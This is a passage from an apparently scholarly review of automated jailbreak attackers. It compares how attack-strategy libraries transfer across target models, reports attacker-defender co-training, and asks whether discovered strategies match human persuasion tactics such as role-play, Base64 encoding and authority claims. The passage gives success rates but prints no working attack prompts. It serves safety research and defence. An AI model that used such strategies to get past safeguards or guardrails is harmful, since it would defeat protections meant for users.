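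Transfer looks much better when measured by ASR@10 than by ASR@1. On Claude Opus 4.6, ASR@1 is 13.2% and ASR@10 is 52.8%. If every request had the same 13.2% chance of success at each attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed on 76% of requests. The lower actual figure suggests that some requests are fairly easy for this attacker and others nearly impossible.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for the same target, 71.0% within ten attempts. That figure comes from the AdvBench requests. The attacker had not trained against this target, but it had trained on four-fifths of those requests.

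*CoFiBreak* also examines which strategies appeared in the successful conversations on three of the commercial models, using a list of 397 strategies published by other researchers. On each model, the ten most common strategies accounted for 47% to 55% of uses, and the rest were spread across many less common strategies. The most common strategies differed between models, although two of the three had the same top strategy. Since all three models received the same conversations, these differences come from the targets, not the attacker.

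The ranking of strategies within one target is harder to interpret. A strategy may rank high because the target is weak against it or because the attacker uses it often, and counting its uses in successful conversations can't distinguish the two. Even so, a developer who tested a new model with only the ten strategies that worked best on an old one would probably miss much of what this attacker found.

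### AutoDAN-Turbo in 2024 and in 2026

AutoDAN-Turbo tests strategy transfer more directly. In 2024, Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B as both attacker and target. They then froze the library and used it against six other models. The attacker wrote new prompts for each model and read its replies, making up to 150 attempts per request.

Attacks using the library succeeded on 27.5% of HarmBench requests against its original target and on 31.8% to 48.0% against the other six, averaging 39.2%. Liu and colleagues call this strong transferability, but most of the other models may have been easier to attack, and the experiment did not test the same attacker without the library. Replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3-70B as the attacker, while keeping the same frozen library, raised the average over all seven targets from 37.5% to 49.7%.

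Letting the system add new strategies while attacking a new target raised its success rate by at most five points. Either the old library already contained most of the strategies that would work on that target, or the system was not good at finding more.

Three papers from 2026 tested AutoDAN-Turbo again, as a baseline for their own methods. One of them is by Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, whose attacker also draws on a library. The averages below are all for HarmBench requests:

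| Test | Targets | Attempts per request | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Eight models from 2023 and 2024 | Up to 150 | 57.7 |
| Wen and colleagues | Eight models, most from 2025 and 2026 | 10 | 29.6 |
| Wen and colleagues | Five of those eight | 30 | 39.7 |
| Qi and colleagues | Four models from 2026 | 60 | 50.2 |
| *CoFiBreak* | Four commercial models | 10, replayed | 33.7 |

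Allowing fewer attempts explains part of the drop. On the five models that Wen and colleagues tested with both ten and thirty attempts, AutoDAN-Turbo's average success rate rose from 17.9% to 39.7%. The targets and the judge were the same, so the increase came from the extra attempts. Nobody has published a retest with 150 attempts.

Newer targets also explain part of the difference. In the ten-attempt test, which fixed the budget and the judge, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 71.0% of requests on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, and on 3.0% on GPT-5.4. Age isn't the whole explanation, because some models resisted the method from the start. In their original paper, Liu and colleagues reported success rates of 14.5%, 3.0% and 1.6% on three Claude models that were already available in 2023.

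The effect of stricter judges is harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, while Wen and colleagues and Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o and counted only its top score. When Qi and colleagues had a second language model score the same replies, AutoDAN-Turbo's results on the four models changed by less than two points. But both judges used the same rubric, so this doesn't show how the rubric compares with the classifier. *CoFiBreak* kept the HarmBench classifier and measured only 5.7% on GPT-5-mini, so scores can be low even without a change of judge. But that test replayed old prompts, so AutoDAN-Turbo couldn't use replies to choose its next strategy, as it normally does.

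The retests also produced conflicting results. On HarmBench requests sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Wen and colleagues measured a 51.8% success rate with thirty attempts, while Qi and colleagues measured 11.2%, even though they allowed sixty attempts and used a similar judge. The two teams must have set up AutoDAN-Turbo differently, perhaps with another attacker model or a smaller library. This 40-point gap is larger than the difference between the 2024 result and any of the 2026 averages. The retests are good evidence that the 2024 success rates don't carry over to current models under current test conditions, but they can't show how much of the drop comes from the strategies themselves.

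### Does the selector carry over?

A selector has a formula for choosing skills and a set of preferences it has learned so far, and one may transfer to other models without the other. The formula seems to work widely. Wen and colleagues' selector, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each skill's record, beat random order on all eight targets and both benchmarks. But it learned its preferences during the attack on each target, so this result doesn't show whether learned preferences transfer.

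The same is true of the attacker in *DARWIN*. Its library holds 200 strategies, some gathered from public sources and some produced by altering or combining others. A strategy enters the library only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. The library then stays fixed while the attacker uses it against much larger models, with up to 60 calls per request.

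On HarmBench, this attacker averaged a 91% attack success rate across four models from 2026. The best of six baselines, the attacker from *MAGIC* (2026), averaged 67%. The 91% is the strongest result so far for strategy transfer, because strategies filtered with a small model went on to work on frontier models. Filtering doesn't explain all of it, because the attacker also adapts to each target. After each failure, it chooses its next strategy from a table of preferences, which starts out uniform for every new target and benchmark and changes with each result. Without this table, the average fell to 82%, and the number of calls needed on GPT-5.5 rose from 18 to 39.

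Qi and colleagues also tried a simpler system, which chose at random from 200 strategies found through external search. It succeeded on 25% of requests to the most resistant of the four models, compared with 78% for the full attacker. The two systems differ in both their strategies and how they choose them, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

None of these experiments tests whether preferences learned on one target work on another. AutoDAN-Turbo's frozen library comes closest, because it retrieves and ranks strategies using replies and scores from the original target. But the strategies and the ranking were moved to the new target together, so the results can't separate their effects. Learned preferences might transfer poorly, since the leading strategies in *CoFiBreak* differed between targets, and the best single skill of Wen and colleagues failed on every request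 in one combination of target and benchmark. A selector with firm preferences from one target could waste its first attempts on a skill that fails on another.

### When the target trains against the strategies

A model can also change because its developer has trained it on the attacks. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin et al., NeurIPS 2025) studied this by letting an attacker and a defender improve in turn.

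The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, started with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten research papers on jailbreaks. The defender was RR, an open model with unusually strong defences. In each round, the attacker analysed its failures, proposed new strategies, wrote prompts that used them, and trained on the prompts that had worked. The defender then trained to refuse those prompts. To limit forgetting, the defender's training restarted from the original model each round and included ordinary helpful conversations.

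After two rounds, Wang and colleagues tested the different versions against each other on 100 requests that had not been used in training. A request counted as a success if at least one of eight attempts worked:

| Attacker | Defender | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 55 |
| After round 1 | Original | 73 |
| After round 1 | After round 1 | 4 |
| After round 2 | After round 1 | 9 |
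| After round 2 | After round 2 | 7 |

One round of training removed nearly all of the attacker's success. The second round added little for either the attacker or the defender, and the last two rows differ by only two requests. The defender's average score on eleven tests of general ability hardly changed, so its gain in safety did not come from a loss of general ability.

The strategies still worked on LAT, a second well-defended model that took no part in the training. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate on LAT rose from 39% to 57% after the first round and to 60% after the second, compared with a final rate of 7% on the model that had trained against it.

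The mix of successful strategies also changed. Fictional scenarios and role-play were the most common in the first round, with about a quarter of the attacker's successes. In the second round their share fell below 5%, and two other categories became the most common, with nearly a quarter each. The overall success rate had collapsed by then, so even these two categories rarely worked. Still, the shift suggests that the defender had learned to resist a whole category and not only the prompts it had seen.

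Resistance to one attacker may not extend to another, however. Qi and colleagues ran their own attacker against the defender released by Wang and colleagues and succeeded on 92% of requests, using about 21 calls on average. They allowed up to 60 calls per request instead of eight attempts, but the extra calls can't account for the whole difference. If the 7% success rate over eight attempts came from independent attempts with equal chances on every request, 60 attempts would raise it to about 42%. The rest must come from different strategies, adapting to the replies, or differences in the requests and the judge.

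Models trained by a similar method did no better. *MAGIC* also trains an attacker and a defender against each other, and reports that the attacker became increasingly hard to improve but did find new combinations of strategies. *DARWIN*'s attacker succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against three of *MAGIC*'s defenders. Even the sixteen skills that Wen and colleagues took from published research succeeded on 75% of HarmBench requests against one of these defenders within ten attempts, above their 68% average across all eight targets. Training against one attacker's strategies seems to protect a model mainly from that attacker.

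An attacker's success rate can also rise while the quality of its successes falls. *CHASE* (2026) ran three rounds of attack and defence, in which the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% while the average convincingness of its successes fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The families of attack kept the same order of effectiveness throughout.

Training on a wider range of attack strategies may help protect a model, or the filter in front of it, against strategies not seen in training. Qi and colleagues trained a guardrail, a separate model that screens prompts before they reach the target, while their attacker's library grew from 50 strategies to 200. They held out 30 strategies from families not used to train either the attacker or the guardrail. Prompts based on these got past the guardrail 54% of the time at the start of training and 26% at the end. When the attacker's library stayed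 at 50 strategies, the final figure was 49%. The test replayed fixed prompts, so an attacker that could adapt might have done better.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, also keep the defender's knowledge outside the target model. A small auxiliary model looks up similar past attacks in a memory and uses them to block a new prompt or put a warning in front of it. It can handle a new attack once someone adds an example to the memory, without further training, and can protect several targets at once. Zhang and colleagues report that it stopped 98.8% of unseen attacks. If that holds against attackers that adapt to it, a strategy discovered on one model could be used to defend others before anyone has tested whether it works on them.

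### What would a decisive test hold fixed?

A fair test needs the same budget and judge for every method, with the plain request as a baseline. A decisive test of transfer would also use the same attacker model throughout and send the same requests to every target. The attacker would not have used any of these targets to build its library, and people would check a sample of the judge's scores.

The most important control is an attacker that uses the same resources but has no library. Suppose an attacker with a library succeeds on 60% of requests on the original target, and an attacker without one succeeds on 40%. On a new target, both succeed on 80%. The success rate with the library has risen by twenty points, but the library no longer gives an advantage, and a developer could have skipped building it. Neither the replay test of Wen and colleagues nor AutoDAN-Turbo's transfer experiment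 could detect this loss of advantage.

The closest existing comparison is the ten-attempt test by Wen and colleagues. Across eight targets, their original skills solved 68.1% of HarmBench requests, while TAP, which keeps no library, solved 54.6%. On AdvBench the two were almost level, at 72.0% and 70.9%. A written library can therefore beat a search from scratch on many models when the attacker applies it afresh. However, people had already discovered those sixteen strategies, so the comparison did not test strategies that an attacker learned on another target.

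Comparisons that give each method the same number of calls should count the calls used to discover strategies. JailbreakSkill needed about two fewer calls per HarmBench request than TAP. If discovering such a library took 20,000 calls, an attacker would save that many only after about 9,500 requests. A developer who tests each new model on 400 requests would need about 24 models to reach that total, provided the strategies still worked by then.

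A developer could separate the three kinds of transfer by testing the same strategy library in four ways on each new target. The attacker would replay its old messages in the first run and write new ones in the other three, with strategies chosen at random, by the selector with its old preferences, or by a selector that starts with no preferences. If the new messages beat the old ones, the strategies transfer better than their original wording. If the old preferences do no better than random choice, only the strategies are worth keeping. The developer could then train the target on the successful attacks and repeat all four runs to find out whether the training blocked the strategies or only the messages.

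## Do discovered strategies match tactics that people recognise?

A strategy that works on several models is still hard to defend against if nobody can describe it. Two lists from 2024 give a standard for recognising familiar tactics. One comes from research on how people persuade each other, and the other from what chatbot users typed.

### Two lists of human tactics

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology, marketing and language processing. They report 13 broad strategies, although their table has 15 rows. The strategies include appeals to evidence, credibility, social norms, commitment, relationships, emotion and scarcity. They class nine techniques, including threats and false promises, as unethical because these harm the person being persuaded. Each technique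 has a name, a definition and an example of persuading someone to quit smoking.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a model to rewrite harmful requests with a given technique. They produced 20 versions of each of 42 requests for each technique, or 33,600 messages in all. Their target, GPT-3.5, refused the plain requests but answered many of the rewritten ones. The most effective techniques varied with the subject of the request, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

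In a second experiment, the method succeeded on at least 92% of requests on three models. However, each request got up to ten trials and each trial tried all 40 techniques, so the attacker could send up to 400 messages per request. The method had no successes in three trials on two Claude models of the time.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) started with 16,854 prompts from two public logs of chatbot conversations. Moderation software had flagged the conversations, and a lightly safety-trained model had given a harmful reply to each prompt. The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled these tactics across the whole collection and defined new ones, finding 105,438 instances, or about six per prompt. Because the same tactic often had very different names, the researchers grouped the instances by definition, which left 5,688 clusters. The clusters cover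 style, syntax, formatting, genre and context, and include tactics such as hiding harm in humour and blaming the model for refusing.

People probably don't have 5,688 different ways of misleading a chatbot. The two logs gave 2,526 and 3,903 clusters separately, so they seem to share only about 740. Either most tactics are rare or the grouping separates tactics that a person would call the same. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Zeng and colleagues' method has only 40 techniques, but when the researchers ran the same procedure on 398 prompts made with it, they found 118 clusters.

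Later researchers have revised the persuasion list more than the WildTeaming one. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) presents a separate taxonomy based on older research on influence. The researchers began with 45 strategies, found in a pilot that several were hard to tell apart, and ended with 41 in 11 categories. Their list is almost the same size as Zeng and colleagues', but the groups differ. Reciprocity, for example, is an exchange strategy in one and a "linguistics-based" strategy in the other. A dissertation plan, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), proposes having human annotators sort techniques into rational persuasion and manipulation. A single search in December 2026 found no later study in which people checked the WildTeaming clusters, but it could easily have missed one.

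### Social and structural strategies

Some attack strategies would make sense to a human listener, such as claiming false authority, playing a role, or asking for a small favour before a large one. Others depend on how a language model processes text, such as writing a request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits that most people can't read.

The sixteen initial skills of Wen and colleagues show how hard it is to draw the line. They sort the skills into three families by mechanism. The table sorts them instead by whether people do something similar with each other:

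| Kind of strategy | Skills | Closest human behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Role-play, security framing | Pretending to be someone else or to have a professional reason |
| Fictional or distanced | Historical, hypothetical and literary framing, fictional space, story nesting | Asking about something "for a story" or as a thought experiment |
| Disguised wording | Word substitution, multilingual mixing, semantic reversal | Using euphemisms or speaking in code |
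| Structural | Base64 encoding, character perturbation, emoji insertion, code completion, EquaCode, table filling | None that is close |

Ten of the sixteen skills have some human counterpart by this sorting. Seven remain if we leave out disguised wording, which people mostly use to keep a third party from understanding. Zeng and colleagues would count even fewer, perhaps only security framing, because they treat role-play and imaginary scenes as unusual instructions to a machine, not as persuasion. A claim that an attacker "uses human tactics" is therefore hard to interpret unless it defines the term.

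None of the sixteen skills relies on gradual commitment, which takes several messages, because each skill writes only one.

A strategy can also be recognisable without being social, and that may be enough for a developer. Someone who has never heard of Base64 can learn to spot it in a minute, and a program can identify it more reliably than a person can identify an appeal to authority.

### Names that are partly built in

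The written libraries can't show whether an attacker that knew nothing about people would rediscover the techniques of persuasion, because language models trained on human writing helped write or label the strategies. Wen and colleagues took their first sixteen skills from existing research, and a language model diagnosed the failures and wrote the later skills. AutoDAN-Turbo can start with an empty library, but a language model still names whatever seems to have raised the score. STAR's generated strategies begin with a list that a language model wrote. The strategy counts in *CoFiBreak* come from a model choosing labels from a fixed list. In WildTeaming, GPT-4 already had the 35 hand-written tactics when it looked for new ones.

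A model in this position will usually find a familiar name, whether or not it fits. The names aren't always familiar, though. Some of Wen and colleagues' evolved skills are named after ordinary kinds of text or work, such as "transcript" and "research", but one is called "metaframeantagonist".

Latent skills have no names, and nothing in their training makes them match tactics that people know. A researcher could ask a language model to describe each value of z afterwards, but that would bring back the same circularity.

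A blind test would avoid much of this problem. People would sort unlabelled attacks from several skills into groups by tactic. If their groups matched the skills, the skills would be recognisable to people who had not been told what to look for. The researcher could also give the naming model random mixtures of attacks from different skills. If it named these mixtures as confidently as it named real skills, its names would be little evidence that the real skills match recognisable tactics.

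### Putting people into the search

Researchers who work on simulated robots have a similar problem, since most of the behaviours an agent can learn interest no one. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) give the example of football in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*. Running, kicking, sleeping and painting are easy to tell apart, so an agent rewarded only for distinct behaviour gets no extra reward for running and kicking, the two that help it play.

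In their method, a person labels short segments of the agent's behaviour during training, either marking each one as irrelevant or assigning it to a category such as running or jumping. A classifier learns to predict these labels. The agent then receives three rewards, for exploring, for making its skills distinguishable, and for behaviour that the classifier assigns to the intended category. The last reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability for that category, which has the same form as the main term in DIAYN's reward, except that a person chooses the categories. Part of z specifies the category, so that the skills don't all drift into whichever category is easiest to learn.

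An earlier approach asked people which of two behaviours they preferred. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that this becomes inefficient as the number of categories grows. Suppose half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest are split evenly among the useful categories. A segment's label is then informative half the time, however many categories there are. A comparison is informative about a given category only if one segment belongs to it and the other does not. By the paper's formula, the chance of this is about 11% with four useful categories and 3% with sixteen.

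The experiments support the argument. When an agent had to learn to reach different sectors of a circular room, the preference method began to miss sectors once there were four, while the labelling method covered up to sixteen fairly evenly. Hussonnois and colleagues also trained four simulated robots, each with four desired behaviours, and gave each feedback-based method 1,400 responses. After further training on specific tasks, the labelling method was more likely than not to beat every alternative. When the skills were tested without that training, its lead over the preference method was uncertain.

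The labels also showed that undirected discovery rarely produced what the researchers wanted. When they drew segments at random, only 15% of the labels for one robot and 2% for another fell into any of the four desired categories. They therefore used the classifier to pick promising segments, which raised the share above 50% for every robot.

Nearly all of this feedback came from a program that imitated a human labeller. In one small test, the authors themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, and the agent learned much the same skills as it did from simulated labels. The authors and the program disagreed on 30% of labels, partly because the authors accepted near misses that the program rejected. In separate simulations, making 10% of the labels wrong did little harm, but making more than 50% wrong seriously damaged the skills before further training.

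Luan and colleagues' method, COLLIE, requires less from people, who only label behaviour as good, neutral or bad. The program estimates how desirable a new state is from its distance to labelled states, then multiplies METRA's distance reward by that estimate. An agent therefore gets a larger reward for covering distance in good regions than in bad ones. This steers it away from hazards, but the resulting skills have no names, so a person still has to work out what each one does.

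To apply the labelling method to red teaming, people would name the tactic in each of a sample of conversations. This would take longer than labelling robot behaviour. In the test with real people, each segment was a single picture of a path, whereas a conversation might take 30 seconds to read. At that rate, 1,400 labels would take nearly twelve hours.

Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns only skills that people find meaningful. They consider this desirable for control, where a behaviour nobody can name is probably useless. For red teaming it could be a serious drawback, because a string of symbols that looks like noise to a labeller may expose a real weakness. Their labelling interface partly addresses this by letting people add categories during training. If labellers could also see the judge's scores, they could notice that a strange format kept succeeding and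 give it a name.

### Is the label right?

When a library describes a skill as an appeal to authority, researchers first need to check whether people reading the attacks would independently choose the same label. They often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

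The most detailed figures come from conversations between people. Petrova and colleagues used 1,017 dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to a charity. Three language models labelled each of the persuaders' 10,600 messages, and an expert in persuasion reviewed 100 of the labels:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between pairs of models, 41 strategies | Kappa 0.38 to 0.54 |
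| Agreement between pairs of models, 11 categories | Kappa 0.44 to 0.62 |
| All three models chose the same strategy | 34.1% of messages |
| The expert confirmed one model's label | 84 of 100 messages |

The expert's approval rate is much higher than the agreement between models, but the expert saw each label before judging it. Accepting a reasonable label is easier than independently choosing the same one, because several labels may suit the same message. Most of the expert's objections concerned similar strategies, such as emotional appeals and appeals to empathy.

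Petrova and colleagues note that nobody has measured how well people agree when applying a list of 41 persuasion strategies. The human annotators who first labelled part of this collection used a simpler list of ten and scored above 0.70 on a similar measure of agreement. A library with dozens of finely divided tactics may therefore contain finer distinctions than readers can reliably make.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared model and expert labels of the techniques used in everyday conversations between people and chatbots. Each model could name up to three techniques per turn. The best set-up scored 98.1% on accuracy@3, which presumably counts a turn as correct if any label matches an expert's. It scored only 58.3% on precision@3, the share of its labels that were right. On Reddit comments written by people, the best scores were 73.3% for accuracy@3 and 60.8% for precision@3. These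 figures are probably a little optimistic because the researchers picked the best of several models and prompts, and counted a technique as present if either annotator had marked it.

A model with this error rate would inflate any count of strategies, because it would add techniques that the experts didn't see. This is a reason for caution about red-teaming strategy counts that rely on a model's labels. The Tava studies of collapsing attackers have a similar gap, since nobody counted the strategies by hand.

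Another test checks whether an attack contains its intended tactic. When Zeng and colleagues checked their generated messages, 92.9% correctly applied the intended technique, and fewer than 10% overlapped with other methods such as imaginary scenes. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which studies persuasive attacks in several languages, applied a similar check to 120 example prompts covering six techniques. Two annotators, given Zeng and colleagues' definitions, independently rated how well each example preserved its intended technique.

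Such checks can confirm that a tactic is present but not that it's the only one. In the WildTeaming analysis of prompts made with Zeng and colleagues' method, GPT-4 found an average of 3.9 tactics per prompt, although the method assigns each prompt only one technique. GPT-4 may have over-counted, as labelling models sometimes do. But if the count is roughly right, a prompt labelled "appeal to authority" contains, on average, about three other tactics that might explain its success.

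### Does the tactic cause the success?

The most informative test would remove the tactic and leave everything else in place. Suppose 60% of customers buy a sofa when a salesperson tells them that a famous designer recommends it, 55% buy it when the salesperson gives the same pitch without the designer, and 5% buy it with no pitch at all. The full pitch raises the purchase rate by 55 percentage points, but the appeal to authority accounts for only 5 of them. Someone who compared the full pitch only with no pitch could mistakenly attribute the whole increase to authority.

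Zeng and colleagues compared messages rewritten as a full pitch with messages that had no pitch. The rewriting clearly mattered, but the rewritten messages were also longer and more polite, and often asked for something milder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the named technique from the effects of these other changes.

One of their tests of defences comes closer, although it keeps the tactic and changes the wording. A program rephrased each successful message before the target saw it. In the paper's example, the rephrased message keeps the original emotional appeal. Success rates on three models still fell, from 92–94% to 34–60%. If the appeal alone had been responsible, new wording should have made little difference. Some of the drop may be chance, because the original messages had been selected for succeeding at least once. Rephrasing may also have made some requests blunter.

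Structural strategies are easier to remove than social ones. A tester can decode a Base64 message or delete the emojis without otherwise changing the request, but deleting a claim of authority usually means rewriting the sentences around it. A careful test would therefore include a control version with an unrelated sentence of the same length deleted instead, and would send each version many times.

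Researchers can also examine the target model's activations. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded the activations of five open-weight models. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed. On kinds of attack included in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and more than 80% of the time on three. When the researchers left one kind of attack out of the training data, the probes' average accuracy on it was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing.

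The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. The probes may instead have partly learned to recognise each kind of attack and how often it worked, which would not help with a new kind. Success rates varied enough for this to help with kinds the probes had already seen. On one model, the typical method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%.

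To test whether the probes had detected causes of success, Kirch and colleagues shifted the models' activations in the direction that the probes associated with success. With the best settings, this nearly doubled the rate at which the models complied with plain harmful requests, and shifting the activations in the opposite direction made the models refuse more often. What the probes detected evidently influences compliance, but it may not correspond to anything a person would call a tactic.

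The same method could test whether the attack categories people name match differences in how a model responds. A researcher could train a probe on some role-play attacks, then check whether it predicts the success of other role-play attacks better than that of encoding attacks. If it did, "role-play" would describe how the model handles these attacks as well as how they are written.

### What readable names are good for

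Naming a tactic can be useful even if the name doesn't explain why the attack works. WildTeaming used its tactics to build a training set of 262,000 examples, including harmful requests that use the tactics and harmless requests that resemble them in form. The harmless examples teach a model that a role-play request isn't dangerous in itself. Such examples are much easier to write for a tactic that someone has described than for an unlabelled set of successful prompts.

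Zeng and colleagues designed three defences specifically against persuasion and found that they also helped against other kinds of attack. This suggests that persuasion may not be a separate weakness.

A plausible name for a strategy can lead developers to the wrong fix. Suppose an attack claims professional authority and asks for the answer as a table, and it works because of the table. If the developer trains the model to distrust people who mention their jobs, real doctors and engineers will get worse answers, and attackers will still be able to succeed by asking for a table without mentioning a job.

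Even when people persuade other people, their strategies only weakly predict the outcome. Petrova and colleagues tried to predict donations from the categories of strategy used in each conversation. Given one conversation that led to a donation and one that didn't, their model would rank the successful one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the listener's mood and interest substantially improved the model's fit, and a smaller model that combined these with two strategies reached 67%.

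One specific strategy, inducing guilt, did stand out. People donated in 33% of the conversations where persuaders tried it and in 56% of the others. The gap was about the same whichever of the three models supplied the labels, although all three agreed on only 16 of the conversations, so rough labels can still point to a real pattern. But donation rates were lowest when guilt first appeared late in the conversation, perhaps because persuaders turned to it after other approaches had failed. The logs of an automated attacker could mislead a developer in the same way, because a tactic that the attacker saves for difficult requests will look weak even if it's the best choice for them.

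A developer can use names to organise test cases and suggest fixes, as long as someone checks each name before relying on it as an explanation. Skills without a recognisable name are also worth keeping in the library if they keep succeeding. The developer can train the target directly on the attacks they produce, as OpenAI does with attacks from GPT-Red, and look for an explanation later.
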